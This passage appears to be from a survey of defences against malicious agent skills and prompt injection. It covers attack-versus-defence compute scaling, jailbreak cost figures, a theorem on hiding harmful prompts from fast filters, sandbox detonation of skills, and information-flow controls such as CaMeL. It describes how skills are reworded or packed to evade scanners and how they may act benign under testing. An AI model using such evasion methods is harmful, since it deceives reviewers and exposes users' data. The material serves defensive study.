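Speed matters as well as accuracy. Generic decryption let defenders respond faster than virus writers could build new mutation engines, but CAITLYN's attacker needed at most five tries. In the main experiment, 59 of the 77 attempts to write new rules produced nothing usable. By default, CAITLYN also waits an hour between updates and allows ten a day, and an attacker with an automated rewriter could finish many rounds between updates. A marketplace does have one advantage, which is that it can apply each new rule to every skill it has already approved.

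The 50 cases that the attacker could not rewrite are the most encouraging part of the result for defenders. Each round of updates leaves the attacker with fewer choices if the updates keep finding features that an attack needs, but changes little if they mostly capture specific wording. The experiment required the attacker to keep the same target, whereas a thief who can receive stolen data at a new address could change it.

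## 2024 to 2026: measuring whether computing power favours attack or defence

CAITLYN's attacker had five tries at each case, and the automated searches that beat four injection filters had up to 800. The number of tries is a poor measure of effort, because one try may be a single simple query while another takes thousands of calculations on a copy of the reviewer. Some researchers therefore measure both sides' effort as computing power, or compute, counted in basic arithmetic operations. Cryptographers have long judged ciphers similarly, by how much work it takes to break them.

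An attacker uses compute to write and test versions of a text. A defender uses compute to train the reviewer and to run it on every text. If both sides double their compute and attacks succeed more often as a result, extra compute favours the attacker.

### Training classifiers against attack

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, applied this idea to models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most of them were classifiers, which read a text and chose one of two answers, much like an LLM reviewer. In one task the model decided whether an email was spam, and in another whether a film review was positive. The attacker took a text that the model had classified correctly and tried to change the model's answer by adding a short, usually meaningless string. In the strongest attack, the attacker had a full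 copy of the model, including its parameters.

Bigger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the open Pythia family, and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

The researchers defended the models with adversarial training, much like the retraining in rounds that Tong and colleagues used on PDF detectors. In each round, they attacked 200 more training texts and then trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same level of protection, but they used more compute overall because each round took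 more.

Howe and colleagues then compared the two sides' costs on the spam task. Their first figure has one line for each size of model. The horizontal axis gives the compute spent on adversarial training, and the vertical axis gives the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means that

attack compute needed ∝ (defence compute)^s

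If the defender doubles its compute, the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate rises by a factor of 2^s, where s is the slope. At a slope of 1, an attacker who also doubles its compute keeps the same success rate. The slope was below 1 at every size. At a hypothetical slope of 0.5, a defender who uses four times as much compute only doubles the compute the attacker needs. An attacker who also uses four times as much then has twice what it needs for a 2% success rate, so it succeeds more than 2% of the time.

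The lines for larger models were higher and further to the left, so the attacker needed more computing power to match the same amount used for defence. The attacker's advantage therefore shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computing power than defending it.

### Why the trend may not continue

No model in the study had reached that point, so the prediction depends on extending the trend to much larger models. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. When the researchers moved the added string slightly, larger models kept most of their protection, but after a bigger move no model reliably did. Attacks written in ordinary prose differ even more from those used in training.

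The two axes also measure different things: one shows the computing power used to train the defender's model, which happens once for any number of texts, and the other shows the computing power used to attack a single text. The graph therefore compares how quickly the two amounts grow, but not the total each side uses. It also leaves out the computing power needed to run the reviewer on each text, which rises with the model's size.

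In October 2026, Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data from this study. The analysis was preregistered, meaning that Canale fixed the method and the decision rule before looking at the results. Canale asked how much compute adversarial training needed to bring the attack success rate on spam down to 10%. For a model with N parameters, the answer was

defence compute ∝ N^0.60

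Doubling the model's size therefore multiplied the compute needed for defence by about 1.5. The compute for the model's original training doubled, so defence compute fell as a percentage of it, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The attack in this test always had the same number of steps, and each step takes about twice as much compute on a model twice the size. The attacker's compute therefore grew faster than the defender's, which fits the attacker's shrinking advantage that Howe and colleagues found. But this is not independent confirmation, because it comes from the same data.

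The exponent is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78, and the analysis only covers models up to 2.6 billion parameters. The smaller models also had more rounds of training, against attacks that strengthened more slowly. Canale thinks this may have inflated the compute figures for those models and made the exponent too low.

When Canale's models were trained against only a weak attack that tried random strings, the strong attack's success rate never fell to 10% at any model size. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. Developers of a language model reviewer may have the same problem if they train it only on attacks that are easy to collect.

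### What a successful attack costs

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compute each jailbreak method used against chat models before it had succeeded on half of a set of harmful requests. The table gives the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family, in trillions of operations per request.

| Attack method | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase |
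|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20-fold |
| Rewriting by a language model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5-fold |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold |

Much of the twentyfold increase in compute for gradient search comes from having to run a model 14 times as large at every step. Rewriting by a language model is the method most like rewording a natural-language payload, and the compute it needed rose only 2.5-fold overall and just 15% from 3 to 7 billion parameters. A larger model was thus a much better defence against attacks that need a lot of compute than against those that need little, and an attacker who can choose will prefer attacks that need little.

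Safety training also had mixed effects. A small model with extra safety training took more computing power to break by rewriting than the original model. But gradient search reached a 50% success rate against the safety-trained version within the ten queries allowed, which it had never done against the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on attacks written in natural language, which gradient search does not resemble. None of their attacks adapted to a particular defence, so a determined attacker could need less computing power.

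These figures include the computing power used to run the target model in the attacker's total. That is right for an attacker who practises on a private copy, but when an attacker submits a skill to a marketplace, the marketplace supplies the computing power for the review.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

More computing power also makes models more capable, and SkillMutator's tests of skill scanners had suggested that detection depends on how the reviewer's capability compares with the writer's. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compared attacker and target capability across more than 600 pairs of models. In each pair, one model attacked the other with jailbreaks written in ordinary language, with up to 25 tries at each harmful request. The study measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice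 exam.

Models with higher scores were better attackers and harder targets. An attacker did well while it matched or exceeded its target, but success fell sharply once the target was more capable. The researchers fitted a curve for each target. If a is the attacker's exam score and t the target's, both as fractions, the median curve is

odds of success = 0.45 × [a/(1 − a) ÷ t/(1 − t)]^1.73

Odds here are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The table applies the formula to a target that scores 60%.

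| Attacker's exam score | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 71% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 20% | 2% |

A person's ability to write jailbreaks stays much the same from year to year, so Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. The same curve implies that a reviewer left unchanged becomes easier to attack as attackers move to better models, shifting from the bottom row of the table towards the top. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

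Capability did not fully explain resistance to attack, since four early models in Meta's Llama family resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. The median curve leaves these models out because they fit so poorly. Heavy safety training probably made them resistant, but the Llama 2 models among them were also known for refusing harmless requests. A reviewer made resistant in the same way might produce too many false positives to be useful.

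Most importantly, the study tested jailbreaks, where the attacker has to make the target produce something harmful. An LLM reviewer only has to recognise an attack, which may be easier. But a natural-language payload can look like a legitimate instruction, whereas the jailbreaks asked for plainly harmful things. A general exam is also only a rough guide to how well a model attacks or reviews. In SkillMutator, a small model trained for the task caught about as many attacks as a much larger general one.

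Every closed frontier model in the study scored higher than the strongest attacker, which scored about 62%. The results therefore don't directly show what happens when a frontier model faces a more capable attacker.

### The reviewer has to read everything

An attacker and a marketplace can often rent the same models. If they do, the gap in capability is zero, and the attacker's success rate within 25 tries is 31% on the median curve for jailbreaks. In practice the attacker may use a more capable model than the marketplace, because the marketplace has to pay to review every text and the attacker pays only to write the malicious ones.

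If a share b of all texts is malicious and both sides spend the same in total, the attacker can spend 1/b times as much on each text as the defender. That is 50 times as much when 2% of texts are malicious, and 1,000 times when 0.1% are. Marketplaces and email companies may have far larger budgets than their attackers, but they still have to justify the cost of each check, and nearly all of those checks are on harmless text.

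SkillMutator estimates that reviewing 900,000 skills with GPT-5.4 would cost $25,000, or about 2.8 cents each. Repeating the review daily would cost about $9 million a year.

*The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, May 2026) measured what an attacker pays to have a language model write variants of a malicious program. It reported that Claude Opus 4.6 produced 200 versions of a program that steals files, and that every version worked in an isolated test environment. The average price per version was $0.41 in one setting and $0.73 in another that gave more varied programs. These prices include a discount for reusing parts of earlier prompts, and without it they would be $0.44 and $1.16. The discounted prices are a little below the $1 per variant in the earlier profit model.

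If 2% of submitted skills are malicious, a marketplace that uses GPT-5.4 pays for 50 reviews, or about $1.40, for each malicious skill. This is two to three times the discounted price of a variant. If 0.1% are malicious, it pays about $28, or roughly 40 to 70 times the price of a variant. The comparison is loose because a skill is not the same thing as a program and the two prices come from different models. Still, it suggests that the cost of reviewing harmless skills can matter more than the price of a single review.

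In the more varied set of programs, a method that groups programs by structure could not place most versions of three of the program's four parts in any group. Yet a single signature matched all the programs, because the study had divided the program into parts that referred to each other by fixed names. Hortea and colleagues call this variety "wide but shallow". This is somewhat encouraging for defenders, since a program that looks new in most respects may still contain something a very old method can find.

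The result is less reassuring as a forecast, though. The researchers already had all the versions when they looked for the signature, and they did not measure how many harmless programs it would flag. The fixed names also came from the study's design, and other programs of this kind need not contain them.

The study also concerns code, and neither the price nor the signature applies directly to prose. Part of the cost came from requiring each program to run and pass a series of tests. A paragraph of instructions is shorter and will often still work after rewording, so a new version probably costs much less. Prose has no fixed names linking its parts, so a signature would have less to match.

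A marketplace can save money by sending only suspicious texts to an expensive reviewer, as Anthropic does with its two-stage jailbreak filter. This saves money only if the first stage clears most texts on its own, so an attacker may need to fool only the cheaper model. Operators can also let a reviewer reason for longer about a difficult text, but longer reasoning may not make up for weak training. In tests on models that read both images and text, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra compute at run time gave a lightly hardened model little protection against strong attacks and noticeably more against weaker ones.

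### A theorem about fast filters

A reviewer that must be cheap to run will usually do less computing than the agent it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under a cryptographic assumption, for some language models no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt.

The assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a long time to solve, however many computers work on it at once. In the best-known version, the maker multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and publishes n along with a starting number r and a number of steps t. The solution is

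r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who doesn't know p and q has to start from r and square the result t times, one step after another. The maker has a shortcut, which is to replace the exponent 2^t by its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

As a small example, let p = 5, q = 11, r = 3 and t = 10. The solver starts with 3 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 55 each time, and gets 26. The maker divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 40, gets a remainder of 24, and calculates 3^24 mod 55, which is also 26. The shortcut saves little work here, but an enormous amount when t is in the billions.

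The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful instruction. The attacker encrypts the instruction, using the puzzle's solution as the key. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like random digits. A program that writes varied, innocent prompts uses random digits to choose its words. The attacker replaces those digits with the puzzle and the encrypted instruction, and the result reads like any other innocent prompt.

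Ball and colleagues then construct a language model that recovers the digits from the prompt, takes the time needed to solve the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from an innocent one, because that would mean distinguishing the disguised digits from random ones, which the assumption rules out. The filter's detection rate on these prompts can therefore be no more than negligibly higher than its false-positive rate, so it can block nearly all of them only by blocking nearly all the innocent prompts too.

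Like Cohen's theorem about viruses, this is an existence result. It shows that some model defeats every fast filter, but not that any model in use does, and it gives no estimate of how many attacks a real filter would miss. An ordinary agent doesn't decode the word choices in a skill file and solve a puzzle it finds there. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real losses. They cite the theft of more than $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Experts had seen the flaw as a theoretical curiosity. This example is a fair reason to take the theorem seriously, though it isn't evidence about today's reviewers.

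The assumption about speed also matters, because the main theorem doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues argue that such a filter would be pointless, since its owner could use it in place of the model. This is less convincing for agents. A company might sensibly pay for two equally capable models and have one check what the other is about to read, at least where a mistake would be very damaging. Ball and colleagues also have results for slower filters, but those for prompts require the model to hold a secret key that helps the attacker, which is even less ordinary.

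Antivirus emulators had a practical form of the same weakness, since they missed viruses that took longer to decrypt themselves than a scanner could wait.

The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal calculations while the model runs. The linear probe in Anthropic's newest jailbreak filter has that access, so it can use what the larger model has already computed. A marketplace that checks a skill in advance can't get this access, because it doesn't know which agent will load the skill or what else that agent will be reading.

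## 2025 and 2026: checking what an agent does instead of what the text says

An attacker can reword a malicious skill endlessly, but a skill that steals a document still has to send it to the attacker. For a similar reason, antivirus companies began running suspicious programs to observe their behaviour, and in 2026 several research teams tried this with agent skills. Other researchers stopped trying to recognise attacks and restricted what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text.

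### Running a skill with fake secrets

In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that malicious skills rewritten to evade detection got past each of eight scanners more than 90% of the time. They then built SkillDetonate, which gives a skill to an ordinary agent in a sandbox and records the effects.

SkillDetonate controls what the agent receives when it tries to open a file. The skill's own files open normally. If the file is on a list of sensitive files, such as those that hold passwords and access keys, the agent receives a marker like "#data1" instead of the contents. All other files appear not to exist.

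SkillDetonate then follows the marker. The agent's language model has seen only "#data1", so if it later puts "#data1" in a command, that information must have come from the sensitive file. Outside the model, SkillDetonate records which programs read and write which files. Once a program has read marked data, every file it writes also counts as marked. Compressing or encrypting the data doesn't help the attacker, because SkillDetonate tracks files and programs, not the exact bytes.

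SkillDetonate labels a skill malicious if it breaks either of two rules. Marked data must not go to a network address outside an approved list, and the skill must not write outside approved folders or install programs from untrusted sources. Some skills write new instructions for the agent while they run, and SkillDetonate has the agent follow those too.

To catch the malicious PDF skill this way, a tester would have to put a form in the sandbox and list it as sensitive. SkillDetonate could then detect the skill sending the form to the stranger. It would also flag a legitimate skill that sent forms to an online conversion service, unless the tester had approved that service's address.

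### How well it worked

On a benchmark of 150 synthetic malicious skills, each in its original form and two rewritten versions, SkillDetonate detected about 97%. It wrongly flagged harmless skills in three of 150 tests (2%), but the true rate is uncertain because the count is so small. At these rates, if 2% of the skills on a marketplace were malicious, about half of the skills it flagged would actually be malicious.

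On 622 real malicious skills, SkillDetonate detected 87% on average across the same three forms. Ji and colleagues had left out 81 others whose harmful behaviour they could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. A marketplace can't leave such skills out, and if SkillDetonate missed all 81, its detection rate would be about 77%. The false-positive rate comes only from the benchmark, so nobody has yet measured how often SkillDetonate would flag harmless skills on a real marketplace.

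Each check took an average of 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). That is acceptable for a single check before publication, but rescanning 900,000 skills every day would require about 1,600 sandboxes running around the clock.

The researchers also switched off parts of SkillDetonate to find out what each contributed. Without flow tracking, the detection rate on the benchmark hardly changed, but the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%, because a harmless skill that opened a sensitive file and also used the internet looked the same as one that sent the file away. If 2% of skills were malicious, only about one alarm in nine would be right. When the agent no longer followed instructions that appeared during the run, detection of one of the two rewritten forms fell from 95% to 30%.

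### How rewriting affected the other scanners

Ji and colleagues also ran a pattern-based scanner from Cisco and a plain LLM reviewer on the same real skills. The reviewer used the same model and agent software as SkillDetonate, but only had to say whether each skill was malicious. The "packed" skills resemble packed malware because their harmful part is not visible until they run.

| Detector | Original skills | Rewritten | Packed |
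|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's pattern-based scanner | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Plain LLM reviewer | 84.1% | 79.4% | 56.6% |
| SkillDetonate | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% |

The pattern-based scanner performed best of the three on the original text but was nearly useless after the attacker changed it. The LLM reviewer's performance fell by less than five percentage points after rewriting. This fits the idea that a reviewer that understands the text depends less on exact wording.

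But the comparison is unfair to Cisco's pattern-based scanner, because the rewriting program tested its changes against that scanner and kept those that removed a warning. It never tested them against the LLM reviewer, so the 79.4% doesn't show that the reviewer would withstand someone trying to fool it. A static evaluation like this can be as misleading as PIGuard's perfect score against a fixed attack. On the benchmark, another research team's disguise method lowered the reviewer's detection rate from 55% to 38%, though that method had not adapted to the reviewer either.

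SkillDetonate's stable results have the same limitation, because the rewriting was designed to leave a skill's behaviour unchanged and nobody tried to change the behaviour to avoid detection. But SkillDetonate did catch 89% of the skills disguised by the outside method, so it works on more than the rewriting its designers had in mind.

### Other sandbox checks

*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) runs each skill on tasks chosen to bring out its particular risks. A language model identifies what the skill might touch, such as private files or the agent's memory. It then writes a plausible user request and fills the sandbox with suitable files and fake login details. For example, a skill that sorts files may look harmless until it runs in a folder that contains access keys.

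In a test on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills, the sandbox method detected 88% of the malicious ones and flagged 8% of the harmless ones. A scanner that used a language model to judge the skills detected 98% of the malicious ones but also flagged 90% of the harmless ones. Lan and Xiao then rewrote 20 malicious skills over several rounds, each time keeping the version that best evaded the static scanners. Two scanners that had caught all 20 caught none after one or two rounds, while the sandbox method still caught 19 or 20. As in the SkillDetonate study, the rewriting was not aimed at the sandbox.

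Another experiment gives a clearer measure of how much a sandbox adds to an LLM reviewer. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested the same language model on 140 skills, varying the evidence it was given. The model's F1 score was 0.70 when it saw only each skill's contents. Adding a record of what happened in a sandbox raised the score to 0.85, and then adding the findings of fixed rules raised it to 0.89. The full system caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 5 of 60 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner, with its optional language model switched on, caught the same share of malicious skills but flagged 40 of the 60 harmless ones. The comparison with Cisco's scanner is less informative because the two systems' language models may also differ in quality.

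Behaviour can still be ambiguous. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) selected 4,287 suspicious skills from 98,380 and ran them in sandboxes. The runs flagged 762, but two researchers who reviewed those by hand confirmed only 157 as malicious, about one in five. Most of the others were harmless tools for security testing, managing passwords or diagnosing software faults, whose legitimate functions can look like an attack.

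### Assuming that an agent can be fooled

A sandbox check still has to separate malicious skills from harmless ones. In December 2025, David C advised developers to assume instead that some attacks will mislead the model. In an older flaw called a confused deputy, someone without access to a resource tricks a program that has access into using it for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools, and to limit it with ordinary code.

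One simple rule is that an agent can access only what the author of the text it is reading can access. An agent reading a stranger's email could summarise it but could not open the company's files, because the stranger can't open them either. This is a strict version of least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access it needs for its task.

David C also tells buyers to beware of products that claim to stop prompt injection, and warns against filters that block known bad phrases. The warning about filters applies more to pattern-based scanners than to LLM reviewers, which can recognise a request phrased in unfamiliar words.

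Reducing access this far is a problem when a task needs both a stranger's text and private data, such as answering a customer's question from the company's records. Information-flow control, which adds enforceable rules to information-flow tracking, allows finer distinctions.

### Following where data came from

Microsoft researchers applied the method to agents in a system called FIDES, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes. Each piece of data carries two labels. One records whether it comes from a trusted source, and the other records who may read it. Anything the agent produces from several pieces of data inherits the strictest combination. If any input is untrusted, so is the result. For permission to read, the rule is

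readers of the result = people who may read every input

If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read the sales figures, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a customer's file, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

Ordinary code checks these labels before the agent acts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that lets the agent send data if every recipient is allowed to read it, or if only trusted information influenced the decision to send it. *Flowsh* (2026) explains that the second condition lets data go to someone who isn't on the list of permitted readers, but only when an attacker can't have influenced the choice.

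Suppose a stranger's email tells the agent to forward sales figures. After reading the email, the agent is working from untrusted information, and the stranger isn't permitted to read the figures. Both conditions fail, so the system blocks the message or asks the user. If the user had requested the same action and the agent had not yet read anything untrusted, the system would allow it. Rewording the email makes no difference, because the labels show where the instruction came from however it is worded.

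A single untrusted email can make everything the agent does afterwards untrusted. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published in 2025, deals with this by using two models, an idea that Willison had proposed in 2023. The first model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The program might find Bob's latest email, have the second model extract an address from it, and send a document there. The second model has no tools. An attacker who fools it can make it return the wrong address but can't add a step to the program. CaMeL also records that the address came from an email, so a rule can stop the program from sending a confidential document there.

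CaMeL checks the origin of the data in each action, unlike a sandbox around the whole agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

The guarantee holds only if somebody has labelled the data correctly and written the right rules. It also fits emails and web pages better than skills, because Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user and the agent's tools are trustworthy and that the attack arrives in outside data. A skill is supposed to give the agent instructions. Treating those instructions as trusted lets a malicious skill direct the agent, but treating them as untrusted may stop even a legitimate skill from starting an important action. Rules about who may read data could still prevent the PDF skill from sending the form to a stranger, but a marketplace would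 still have reason to review skills.

### How many tasks the agent can still complete

Restrictions can block legitimate work as well as attacks. Kolluri and colleagues report that such designs reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. Attacks that a language model revised in response to failures succeeded less than 2% of the time. But CaMeL also lowered the share of tasks the agents completed when there was no attack, by 25 to 51 percentage points. It was the most effective of ten defences overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. ROPE, which also tracks where data came from, caused a smaller loss of at most 7 points on three models. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so an outside test would be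 useful.

Smaller models have particular trouble with CaMeL because they must write a program that runs. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL with 15 open models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9%. With one model, 68% of attempts produced no program that could run.

CaMeL also uses more computing power. In tests by Xu, Liu and Nakayama, it used more than three times as many tokens as an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o, a larger model, CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as much input and 2.7 times as much output on the median task.

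The results are worse when an agent has to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 tasks that all require this, compared with only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo. Each new task also includes a useful instruction from an outside source, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. The table gives results with GPT-4o. Task completion was measured in runs without an attack, and the runs with an attack used fixed attacks.

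| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Filters text | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools that the task seems not to need | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Has a model write and update rules for using tools | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Checks actions against an initial plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
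| CaMeL | Runs a program written in advance | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks because its program has to be written before the agent learns what the checkout page requires. FIDES, which this test did not include, is more flexible because its agent may read the page and accept tighter restrictions afterwards. Of the filters, PIGuard blocked useful instructions along with malicious ones, and PromptGuard 2 let many attacks through.

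Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so these figures describe an agent working alone. But the problem is general. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, concludes that most can't support tasks where the right action depends on something the agent reads.

CaMeL's figures vary widely between tests. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77.0% of tasks in its comparison. The paper's own system, Argus, blocks a single suspicious process or connection and lets the agent look for another way to finish. Argus reduced task completion by only 0.7 percentage points on average. A restriction may therefore reduce task completion less if it stops one action instead of the whole task.

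Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on what an attack would cost. Let a be the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, H the harm from a successful attack and v the value of a completed task. If a defence lowers the attack success rate from s₀ to s₁ and the share of tasks completed from u₀ to u₁, it pays when

a × (s₀ − s₁) × H > (u₀ − u₁) × v

In the CapLite tests, CaMeL lowered the attack success rate from 16.7% to 0.1%. If a task is worth $1 and one task in 1,000 contains an attack, CaMeL is worth using only if a successful attack does more than about $2,100 of damage. An attack could easily do that much damage through an agent that controls a company's payments, but perhaps not through one that recommends restaurants. In the same tests, Progent stopped fewer attacks but lost fewer tasks, and its break-even point is about $1,300 of damage. These figures leave out the cost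 of tokens and assume that attackers don't improve.

### Asking the user

Many agents already ask their users before doing something risky, such as deleting files or running code. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this makes the usual comparison unfair, because the restricted agent is tested with no human help, while the unrestricted agent would need constant supervision to be safe. They propose also counting how often each agent has to ask its user.

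Information-flow control can reduce how often an agent asks for approval, because the agent needs it only for actions that its rules don't already allow. On AgentDojo, a basic version reduced the number of requests by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks. Prudentia, an agent designed to take the rules into account when planning, reduced requests by a factor of up to 1.9. It also completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when neither could ask for help.

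Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items. An agent that treats the email as untrusted may have to ask ten times, whereas Prudentia can ask once whether to trust the email. But if an attacker has added an eleventh item, a careless approval covers that item too.

The counts come from runs without attacks and assume that the user approves every necessary action. They don't measure whether people would notice a harmful request among many harmless ones. Axelsson's argument about false alarms suggests that people might miss it, because users who almost always click "yes" have little reason to read the next request carefully. Fewer requests should help if each one contains enough information for the user to judge it.

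### How agents differ from programs

A processor executes a program's instructions exactly, but an agent decides what to do with a skill's text. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that the evidence may vary between runs for this reason, and that one uneventful run doesn't prove a skill harmless. Suppose an agent obeys a harmful instruction in one run out of ten. One test would miss the attack 90% of the time. After n independent tests, the chance of having seen it is

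1 − 0.9^n

It takes 22 tests to reach a 90% chance of catching the attack, which would take SkillDetonate nearly an hour for one skill. If the marketplace ran only one test and approved the skill, and 1,000 people each used it once, the attack would hit about 100 of them.

The agent in the sandbox may also behave differently from the one a customer uses. A cautious model may refuse a harmful instruction that another model may later obey, leaving SkillDetonate nothing to record. SkillDetonate missed real malicious skills mainly because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to follow every instruction in a skill, much as malware analysts force a program through branches it would not normally take. A tester would still have to decide which of the resulting actions an ordinary agent might take.

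Lan and Xiao count a skill as malicious even if the agent refuses to run the harmful part. In one case, a skill that claimed to tidy up reports contained a script that would send login data to a remote server. The agent found the script and refused to run it, so no data left the sandbox, but the skill still failed the check. Counting refusals catches attacks that SkillDetonate would miss. It also relies again on a language model's reading of the skill, which an attacker may be able to influence by rewording the text.

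Other harmful branches never run because the test lacks something they need. SkillDetonate missed some skills that needed a working server or a particular account. Lan and Xiao supply imitation services, but they acknowledge that a skill may still respond to a request or situation they haven't tried. Malware analysts have the same problem with programs that need a certain date or network, though a skill's trigger can be anything the agent can understand, including the topic of a conversation.

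Ji and colleagues expect malicious skills to make an agent behave well during testing, much as some malware stays inactive in an emulator. More realistic sandboxes and repeated runs with different requests should make this evasion harder, but the researchers don't expect any sandbox to reveal every hidden behaviour, for reasons that go back to Cohen's theorem.

Some harms involve no forbidden action. In David C's recruiter example, the hidden line in the CV only has to change the model's score. The model is supposed to read the CV and return a score, so there is no stolen file to trace or strange address to block. A shopping assistant that recommends the wrong product, or a summary that leaves out the bad news, is just as hard to detect from the agent's actions. Truong-Le and colleagues cite research in which a skill led coding agents to recommend software packages that an attacker had chosen.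 The damage would come later, when a developer followed the advice.

CapLite has the same gap. It requires the recipient, amount or other target of an important action to appear in the user's own request, and it stopped all 13,935 attacks that needed the agent to use a tool. It offers no defence against another AgentDojo attack, which only asks the agent to include a particular sentence in its answer. It also leaves the text of messages unrestricted, so an injected instruction could change the wording of an email to the right person.

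Information-flow control could label such an answer untrusted, but it would give the same label to nearly every summary of outside text, honest or not. To find the misleading summaries, someone has to compare each one with its sources and with what the user wanted to know. A language model can attempt that comparison, but the text it reads may have been written to mislead it.
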